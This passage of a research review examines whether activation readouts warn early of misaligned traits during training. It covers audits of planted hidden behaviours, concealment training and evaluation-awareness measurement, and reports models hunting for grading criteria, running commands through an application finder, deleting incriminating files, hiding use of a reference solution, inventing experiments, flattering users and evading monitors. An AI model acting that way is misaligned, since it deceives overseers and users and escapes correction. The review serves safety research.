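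Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, included forced answers in a comparison on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They could decode the final answer from activations far earlier than a monitor reading the text could, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. The long lead on easy questions is unsurprising, because a model that can recall the answer has little left to work out after reading the question. The models seemed to reason more genuinely on difficult, multi-step questions.

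### Tool choices before the reasoning starts

Tool use is a convenient test of how early a decision forms, because a call to a tool such as a search engine or a calculator is easy to score and seldom harmful. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning. Across two benchmarks, the probes predicted tool calls with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model and benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the other. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and then recovered.

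To test whether this signal affects the choice, the researchers steered the models with the difference between their average activations before tool calls and before other answers. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they were adding or suppressing tool calls. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar size reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but under steering its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

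The direction therefore influences the choice. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding it while the model reasoned and answered, so the test doesn't show that the activations before the reasoning had already determined the outcome. *Why2Speak* (2026) provides some evidence that reasoning can matter. It examined cases in which a model stated the wrong type of intervention. In the base model, a probe's prediction matched the stated type in 26% of these cases before the reasoning and 40% afterwards. In a version trained for accuracy, the prediction matched in 51% of cases both times.

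Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered which tool a model called by making a single change at the last token of the prompt. Across eight models, the models called the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of cases, compared with 0% to 1% without steering. But the next word the model wrote was the tool's name, so the signal came only one step before the tool call.

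Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a prompt-only baseline, which could have scored highly because some requests in their benchmarks match an available tool and others don't. Wu and colleagues tested a sentence encoder given only the request. It identified the correct tool about as well as the activations did, and on a benchmark with ten similar tools it did better for two of three models. So activations can control an action without predicting it any better than the prompt does.

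A readout of whether a model needs a tool also doesn't necessarily predict whether the model will call it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used activations to predict need with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, but the models often called tools they didn't need. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator for 526 of the 2,085 problems where it needed one (25%) and 600 of the 1,915 where it didn't (31%), so even a perfect readout of need would have predicted its calls slightly worse than chance.

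Cheng and colleagues successfully trained probes for both need and action, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular in the last layers at the final token of the prompt. Similarly, a probe could recognize opportunities to cheat very accurately without predicting whether the model will cheat.

### Measuring the lead from the first bad token

To measure a lead within a response, researchers have to know where the failure begins. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, did this for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. This is a malfunction, not a trait, but the same method would work for any failure with a clear starting point. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of normal responses in a calibration set, then compared its first alarm with the first token of the loop:

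| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | The same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes' AUROCs are almost identical, but only two of the probes flagged most loops in advance. A rule that flagged responses when they reached the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999, but it never flagged a loop in advance. On prompts from new sources, the share of loops that the Llama probe flagged in advance fell to 20%.

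The study compares the probes with alarms based on length, repetition and the model's confidence, but not with one based on the prompt. An alarm based on the prompt would go off before the first word, so it would always be early. A long lead is therefore impressive only if the probe predicts failures better than a prompt-based alarm would.

### A lead in words is not a lead in training

The results above all come from models that had finished training. Jiang and colleagues also ran their monitor while a model was being trained, but they used it to penalize cheating, not to give early warning of it. Wilhelm and colleagues' hacking models had already learned to exploit scoring rules before monitoring began. Suppose a model starts cheating at training step 300, and from then on a probe flags each shortcut 150 tokens before it appears in the text. If the probe's scores were normal at step 290,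 it gives 150 tokens of warning within a response but no measurable warning during training that the model is about to start cheating.

Nghiem and colleagues built a training monitor that reads activations before the model writes anything, but it rarely raised an alarm at an earlier checkpoint than the behavioral evaluation did.

To test whether a probe that works within a response could also give warning during training, researchers would have to run it on checkpoints saved before the behavior appeared, using tasks that give the model a chance to misbehave. In the closest existing evidence, Wilhelm and colleagues' average monitor score rose with the share of hacking examples, fairly steadily in Llama and Falcon and less so in Qwen. But those were separately trained models, and without their hacking rates we can't tell whether the score rose before the behavior changed.

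## Audits of models with a planted hidden trait

A developer often doesn't know which trait to look for. To study this problem, researchers train a model to have a trait and not to admit to it, then give the model to auditors who don't know what the trait is. Some auditors can only exchange text with the model, while others can also inspect its activations. The difference in their success rates shows how much access to activations helps.

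Like the tests of probes on hidden deception, an audit can show whether a readout reveals a trait that auditors miss when they question the model, but not whether the readout reveals it before behavior changes. In an early audit at Anthropic in 2025, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. People can't repeat an audit once they know what the hidden trait is, so later studies have mostly used AI agents as auditors.

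### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some versions defer to users who are wrong, and others subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behavior in some models by fine-tuning them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by fine-tuning them on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behavior.

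Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them further to stop admitting it. An automated tester got the models to admit the behavior, and another model rewrote their answers to remove the admissions. The milder method trained the models on the rewritten answers, and the stricter one, KTO, also penalized the original admissions.

The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model and then listed ten guesses about its hidden trait. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

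The best tools used only text. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and a third had it continue an answer the auditor had begun. With a helper model generating many varied inputs, these tools raised success to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, they did no better than chat, so trying more inputs accounted for much of the gain.

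Five other tools used activations. They included SAE features, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, these tools helped in only one of the four training conditions:

| How researchers planted the behavior | Training against admissions | Effect of activation tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
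| Conversations | Milder | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents | Stricter | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Fell by 3.8 points |

Even the gain in the first row depends on a few behaviors. One model in that group is skeptical of AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. Each group has 14 models, so this model accounts for 5.8 points of the average gain from activation oracles over chat alone. With each of two text tools, the agent discovered the behavior in 15 runs.

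The text tools also benefited from the way the researchers planted the behaviors. Raw text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it led the models to reproduce those documents. On models trained first on conversations and then with the stricter method, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points. The text tools might therefore have a smaller advantage on traits that models acquire in other ways.

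### Why an unnamed trait is harder to find

These results are consistent with the more positive ones for known trait directions. The AuditBench agent had to work out which trait to look for, whereas a researcher who measures sycophancy along a sycophancy direction already knows.

Part of the difficulty is the number of features searched. A single readout rarely gives a false alarm at a threshold of z = 3, but searching all 2.1 million features of the SAE for GPT-4o would give about 2,800 if the noise follows a bell curve. Raising the threshold to 4.9 would reduce that to about one. Detecting a trait would then take 1.6 times the dose or 2.7 times as many prompts, which is a fairly modest increase.

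Interpreting the results is harder. One AuditBench model hard-codes the expected answers to programming tests it can't otherwise pass. The SAE tool found a useful clue, features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also mislead an auditor. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and success with the steering tool fell to 22.3%. However, the agent also misread clear evidence in ordinary text, so a more capable agent might make better use of the same readouts.

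An auditor who suspects a particular behavior can test for it more directly, even without using activations. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tune a model on blatant examples of the behavior while letting only a small share of its trainable weights change. A model that already has a hidden tendency toward the behavior should learn to show it openly with fewer changes.

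One test used five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard ways of drawing out hidden behavior failed to distinguish the models in each pair, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviors but not exact instances of them. Naming a trait can therefore make both behavioral tests and readouts more sensitive.

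### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in words, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a trait first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models at Anthropic. Each NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

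|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. It has three parts:

1. Another model summarizes short texts. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning favors those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation most accurately.
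3. At the same time, the reconstructor practices on these descriptions to reduce its error.

After the first part of training, the descriptions typically account for 30% to 40% of the variation in activations. By the end, they account for 60% to 80%.

A description can help rebuild an activation and still contain false statements. When the text concerned Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a source the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so running an NLA on every token during training is impractical. Describing one activation for each of 115 prompts, the number in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, would take about 57,500 tokens per checkpoint.

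#### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had trained on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favored recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases while hiding the reason. To succeed, an auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model's odd behaviors came from what the model had learned about these biases.

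Agents could find this motive using only conversation and an NLA, whereas earlier tools had not reliably revealed it without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. SAE features did not reliably help. The NLA also helped agents succeed more often when they could search all the training data. When they could search only the early data, which contained the documents about biases, searching alone worked well and the NLA did not improve the results.

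However, the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. It mainly helped them explain behaviors they had already seen. The NLA also had two advantages in the test. It started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the documents. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations. Both choices are reasonable, but an NLA built from an earlier version of a model might do worse.

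#### Unstated evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Claude Opus 4.6 by describing activations at 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

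The 5% threshold is uncertain because the researchers estimated the background rate from only 50 ordinary coding sessions. The method flagged two of them, both about designing evaluations, and the 95% confidence interval for that 4% rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The measured rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, sampling 50 tokens per response would flag about 5% of responses, and sampling 500 would flag about 39%.

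The comparisons between conditions are better evidence. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise. Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness also changed measured awareness as expected. But if the researchers left steering on while recording activations, the NLA may have just described the vector they had injected.

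In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the written responses mentioned testing more often than the NLA detected awareness of it, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage. The researchers did not compare the NLA with asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They argue that such a question could prompt new inferences or a dishonest answer, but the answers would have been a useful baseline.

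### Misalignment that depends on a cue

In 2026 a researcher used a public NLA for Qwen2.5 7B to look for misalignment when the cue that triggers it was absent. The model had become conditionally misaligned by accident. The researcher had fine-tuned Qwen on 10,000 conversations meant to be harmless, and the software had added Qwen's default instruction, which states the model's name and maker, to each one. On 26 questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.99% of the time with that instruction and 2.08% without it. The original model gave none with or without it.

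Two more training runs produced the same pattern. Almost all of the difference came from 18 questions the researcher had written about practical decisions, such as whether to keep driving with grinding brakes. The average difference was only 0.04 percentage points on the eight questions usually used in studies of emergent misalignment, so a standard evaluation could have missed the effect of the cue.

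The researcher scored the NLA's descriptions on five scales, including harm, risk and disregard for constraints. Without the cue, the fine-tuned model's scores didn't differ detectably from the original's on any scale, so the NLA gave no sign of the conditional misalignment. With the cue, the descriptions became more personal in style, but not more harmful.

This is weak evidence against NLAs in general. The public NLA came from the original Qwen, whereas Anthropic's started as a copy of the audited model. The sample also contained almost no misaligned answers.

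A follow-up compared misaligned and acceptable answers with the cue present. At the eighth token of the answer, three of the scales distinguished them with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.84. The researcher didn't test whether the prompt and the first few words of the answer would have distinguished them equally well.

### When concealment features appear

Another researcher followed SAE features through three stages of training in a Llama 3.3 70B model with the same planted motive as the Haiku model. It first trained on documents about reward-model biases, then learned to exploit them, and finally learned to resist questions about doing so. The researcher had compared 3,573 pairs of answers, one concealing the motive and one admitting it, and found 43 features that were more active on the concealing answers in the final model. The table shows the difference in average activation for four of them:

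| SAE feature | After the documents | After learning to exploit biases | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciative deflection | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |
| Feature 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

Three of the features favored concealing answers only after the concealment training. A monitor tracking them would have raised no alarm while the model was learning to exploit the biases. Feature 33404 would have been actively misleading, because it fell by about 90% during that stage.

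The researcher chose these features because they distinguished the answers in the final model, so their high scores there partly result from the selection. The answers came from a dataset built for the concealment training, and the final model had probably trained on them. All three versions processed the same fixed answers, so the scores don't measure how likely each version was to write a concealing answer itself. With only one checkpoint per stage, the analysis can't show whether the features rose before concealment within the last stage.

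### Whether planted traits are unusually easy to read

Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. This raises an objection to all these audits, because a planted trait may be much easier to detect in activations than one that develops during ordinary training.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 small models. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers planted the quirks with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

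Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models made with the most realistic method. That method added the quirk to data from the stage of the model's original training that teaches it to prefer some answers over others. In new models that learned the quirks from the answers of already trained models, the oracles succeeded 16.3% of the time.

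Simply mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing reliably weakened the trace.

The models had about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But the experiment shows that models with similar behavior can differ severalfold in how easily a readout detects the planted trait. A readout's apparent lead over changes in behavior could therefore depend on how researchers planted the trait. The best results also generally required comparing the trained model with the model before training, which a developer monitoring its own run would have.

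### Behavior that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested readouts on behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because of the names "max" and "min". Changing those names reduced the errors to one in 30. An agent had to predict whether such edits would change a model's behavior. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAE features gave it no advantage over reading the conversation.

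Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted trait is easier to spot than the cause of an ordinary mistake because the trait adds something to the activations that is absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt already, and a readout may show both the cause and the mistake without showing that one led to the other. But explaining one response is different from detecting a lasting trait, so this result applies only partly to monitors.

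In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the one a developer faces. They measured whether each of 213 publicly available fine-tuned models had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories of harmful requests. They then tried to predict these changes with probes and with introspection adapters, which are small added modules trained to make a model describe how its behavior has changed.

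For new Qwen3 14B models in familiar categories, the probes were right 66.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always giving the most common answer. Their F1, averaged over the three possible answers, was 61.4 versus 26.2, so they did detect some changes. With new models and new categories, their accuracy fell to 45.0%, below the 48.4% for the most common answer. The researchers' improved adapter reached 56.3%. These readouts could help researchers decide which models to test first, but they are too inaccurate to replace the safety tests.

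Brief fine-tuning gave a clearer result for one natural behavior, fabrication. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues used test prompts on which the model showed no sign of fabrication before fine-tuning. Training 5% of an adapter's weights on examples of fabrication produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. Training the same share produced no effect for anger or drug recommendations. This difference may arise partly because safety training makes the model resist those two behaviors more strongly. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

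## Use as an early warning when frontier models are trained

Anthropic has applied internal readouts to its frontier models, the most capable ones it trains. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In most cases, the readout changed alongside the model's behavior or helped explain behavior that had already appeared.

### Features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

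Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the finished model with a checkpoint from early in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that it worked about equally well on others. They then ran the early checkpoint and the finished model on several sets of prompts and ranked the SAE's features by how much their average activation rose from the first to the second.

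On tests of misaligned behavior, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" rose most on two of the four tests. One of these used honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers read only the activations on the honeypot prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase. General drift is also unlikely to explain it, because features hardly changed on ordinary documents, and the large changes on random chat questions mostly concerned the chat format.

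The readout did not come before the behavior, though. Over the same training, the model had started to write more often that it was being tested. The comparison also used only two checkpoints, so it can't show which change began first. The features did add evidence that evaluation awareness might be present even when the model didn't mention being tested.

The researchers found further signs of this without using activations. They sampled text from an artificially exaggerated model, whose score for each possible next token is

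amplified score = new + α(new − old)

where "new" and "old" are the scores from the finished model and an earlier one. Suppose that training raised the log-odds of a remark about testing from −6 to −4, which is a rise in probability from 0.2% to 1.8%. With α = 1, the amplified log-odds are −2, or 12%. A tester would then need about 25 samples to see the remark, compared with about 170 from the finished model. On the honeypots, amplification made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing more often, and often sooner. A developer who saves checkpoints can use this method too, so it is a fair competitor for any readout that compares them.

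#### What happened when researchers suppressed the features

Growing evaluation awareness during training can improve a model's behavioral scores even if its behavior outside tests has not improved. To measure this effect, Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from directions related to fiction and testing while it worked through 100 honeypots. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions reduced these remarks, and suppressing some of them also led to misbehavior, in at most 8% to 9% of cases. Steering with ten random SAE features produced no misbehavior.

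The effect depended on the test. Suppression led to misbehavior in one or a few cases on 50 research-sabotage prompts, and in none on a test about financial crimes. The earlier checkpoint misbehaved considerably more under suppression than the finished model. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement during training and that the rest is real. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic notes is unusual for this kind of misbehavior.

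The same features would have been poor at flagging individual misaligned responses. In 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier checkpoint, the features only weakly predicted misalignment among those that didn't mention a test.

### Reading transcripts during reinforcement learning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes something closer to an alarm. The researchers monitored activations during reinforcement learning:

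1. They picked SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and unsafe behavior.
2. They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

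In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model couldn't complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened an application finder and used it to run commands. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active at the time.

These readouts responded during the misbehavior, not before it. They may have pointed reviewers to transcripts that nobody would otherwise have opened, but the examples don't show that a monitor reading the text would have missed the misbehavior. The threshold also produces many flags by design, especially with many features, so the sorting in step 4 is essential.

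A third transcript shows a more promising use. The task required the model to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it planned this. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring an implied restriction, while it represented this as wrong, could encourage broader misalignment. Fixing such a task removes a possible cause of a trait before the trait develops. The readout can help with this even if it doesn't change before behavior does, as long as it reveals faulty tasks before the model has trained on them many times.

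The Mythos Preview results also show that an increase in a feature's activation is hard to interpret. When the researchers amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model became less likely to search for login credentials because it refused more often. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehavior and stronger amplification reduced it. An increase in such a feature during training could therefore mean that the model is becoming more reckless or more cautious. The effects of individual features also often changed over post-training, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behavior and the change in its activation.

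### Later models

In June, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. By then, its researchers were running probes on every reinforcement-learning transcript for most of post-training. One of the catches was partly luck, since a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found the reference solution to a programming task in the project's history and used it without telling the user. The model acknowledged the reference in its written reasoning, so a text monitor might also have caught it.

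The same system card comes closest to tracking an internal readout and a text monitor together over training. At several checkpoints of a related version of Mythos 5, the researchers measured grader awareness, the model's recognition that something will score its work. They used a natural language autoencoder as the readout and a text monitor that read the model's written reasoning. Both measures rose during training, mainly in coding tasks whose graders were easier to exploit, but the text monitor flagged far fewer transcripts than the autoencoder.

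Despite that difference, we can't tell from the curves which measure rose first, because their false positive rates weren't matched. The text monitor looked only for references to instructions that the task didn't contain, which is a narrower sign, and a language autoencoder can describe things that aren't there.

Grader awareness affected the model's behavior. For example, steering against it lowered the reward the model earned and made the model less likely to assure users that it had followed their instructions. Anthropic saw mostly effects on presentation and no large increase in misaligned behavior.

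Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with a language autoencoder and by asking the model afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. The three measures correlated only weakly. On tests adapted from real coding sessions, the autoencoder and the model's own answers gave clearly higher scores than on real use, but the probes gave about the same scores. A developer with only the probes could have concluded that the model couldn't tell these tests from real work. For Claude Sonnet 5, also released in June, Anthropic reports that the model's activations largely distinguished tests from real use. It also reports that the model wrote about being tested much more often than earlier models did, so here too the awareness was already visible in the model's output.

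In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used a language autoencoder only to explain behavior in transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early checkpoint. In one, the model compared two strategies for a computer game and wrote that one "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. According to the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations, the model was inventing the experiment. This is useful evidence about whether the model was mistaken or making things up, but a reader could already have found that the claim was false by checking which tools the model had.

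Around this time, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. This evidence was behavioral, and no warning from internal readouts prompted the change.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

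By that account, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. None of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

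This case is weak evidence for internal monitoring. The behavioral tests missed the sycophancy, but the model's behavior had already changed, and users noticed within days. A few hundred questions that a flattering model and an honest one would answer differently might well have been enough to detect it. No published readout shows that internal monitoring would have caught the change. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure a sycophancy direction in the saved checkpoints of that update, and in earlier updates that had made the model friendlier without making it sycophantic. Even a clear result would benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI now knows which trait to measure.

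A warning also has to be convincing enough for someone to act on it. The testers' unease was a kind of early warning, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the favorable numbers. It could easily have done the same with a small rise in an unfamiliar internal score.

### Why developers may still need readouts

Better questions would probably have exposed the problem in GPT-4o, but text is becoming less reliable evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models also evaded a monitor of their actions more often when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

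Anthropic found a similar problem when it told Mythos 5.1 to complete harmful side tasks on Linux computers without alerting a monitor. The monitor, another Claude model, could read everything the agent wrote. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning switched on and about 22% with it switched off. Anthropic had searched for prompts that made the model as stealthy as possible, so these rates are weak evidence of how it behaves by default, but they show that a monitor can miss harmful actions even when it sees the full transcript.

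### A workable monitoring scheme

A readout can be useful here even if it rarely gives much advance notice, as in Nghiem and colleagues' training runs. It is cheap enough to run at every checkpoint, and it can show a developer where to spend a limited budget for thorough behavioral tests. Such a scheme could work as follows:

1. **Test the starting model.** A readout that measures drift can't reveal a trait the model already has, so the developer first needs ordinary behavioral tests and audits of the starting checkpoint.
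2. **Calibrate on harmless runs.** The developer trains on varied harmless data, with the same method and for about as long as the real run, and measures how far each readout moves. A few small runs with a deliberately planted trait show whether the alarm works at all.
3. **Read every checkpoint.** The developer runs the same prompts each time, including some that resemble real use and some with possible triggers. It also records the probabilities of good and bad answers to closely balanced questions.
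4. **Let an alarm trigger targeted tests.** If the sycophancy readout rises, the developer runs a large sycophancy test, not a general safety suite. It also tests some checkpoints at random, because otherwise it would never learn how many changes the readout misses.
5. **Recalibrate after any major change.** A new model, training method or type of task can shift the readout's normal range, as it did for Nghiem and colleagues' monitor.

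The readout should not be part of the reward, because training a model against a readout can make the readout less reliable. With Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitors had revealed, but it never used the monitors' scores as a direct training signal.

Calibration is likely to be the expensive part. A developer that sees no false alarms needs about 150 independent harmless checkpoints to show that the false positive rate is below 2%, by the 3/n rule. Neighboring checkpoints from one run share most of their drift, so they count as far fewer independent checkpoints. Nobody will train a frontier model dozens of times just for calibration. A developer could instead start many short harmless runs from a few saved checkpoints, although these would understate the drift that builds up over a long run.

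### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that a readout has a false positive rate of 2% and that a run has 100 independent checkpoints, all harmless. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A developer that stopped training at every alarm would therefore interrupt most harmless runs. If the 100 checkpoints shared so much drift that they behaved like ten independent ones, the chance of a false alarm during a harmless run would fall to about 18%, but each false alarm would tend to last for several checkpoints. Tracking more traits would make false alarms more likely. Seven independent readouts, each with a 2% false positive rate, would raise a false alarm at about 13% of harmless checkpoints.

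The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common real changes are. Suppose that 1 checkpoint in 200 has truly changed and the readout catches 98% of those. Suppose also that the targeted behavioral test catches 90% of the changed checkpoints it examines and wrongly fails 5% of the harmless ones, independently of the readout. For 10,000 checkpoints, the expected numbers are:

| | Changed | Harmless | Share of positives that are real |
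|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 50 | 9,950 | – |
| Readout raises an alarm | 49 | 199 | 20% |
| Targeted test also fails | 44 | 10 | 82% |

Only about 20% of the readout's alarms are real, even though it is 98% accurate both on checkpoints with the trait and on those without it. The follow-up test raises that share to 82%, and the developer needs to run it only on the 248 flagged checkpoints instead of all 10,000.

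A stricter threshold would also help. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 independent checkpoints to 5%, the false positive rate has to be about 0.05%. About 91% of alarms would then be real, before any follow-up. If the noise follows a bell curve, the trait would have to shift the readout about 30% further than before for the readout to still catch 98% of changes. This moderate loss of sensitivity would delay the alarm, and the leads measured so far are too short to allow much delay.

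If a readout detects a trait before behavior changes, a behavioral test meant to confirm the warning will find nothing, and the alarm will look false. The table avoids this problem only because it assumes that the test can detect 90% of the changes. If the model passes the test, the developer should therefore treat the alarm as unresolved for a while, save checkpoints more often and repeat the test. The developer could also use more sensitive methods, such as answer probabilities or the brief fine-tuning that Kane and colleagues use to draw out hidden tendencies. If the readout stays high and the trait never appears in behavior, the run becomes useful evidence about harmless drift.

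### Cost and changing inputs

Google's experience with Gemini suggests that running the readout will be the easy part. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their probes are used on a finished model to detect misuse, in this case requests for help with cyberattacks. Tracking traits during training is a different task, but the engineering problems are similar.

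The probes need little extra compute because Gemini already computes the activations while it processes a request. Pairing them with a language model as a second classifier gave the best combination of accuracy and compute use. In a hypothetical case where the classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the probe uses 0.001, and the probe sends 5% of conversations to the classifier, the pair uses 0.051 units per conversation. That is about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. Anthropic's transcript monitoring also starts with readouts that need little compute, and a Claude model then examines what they flag.

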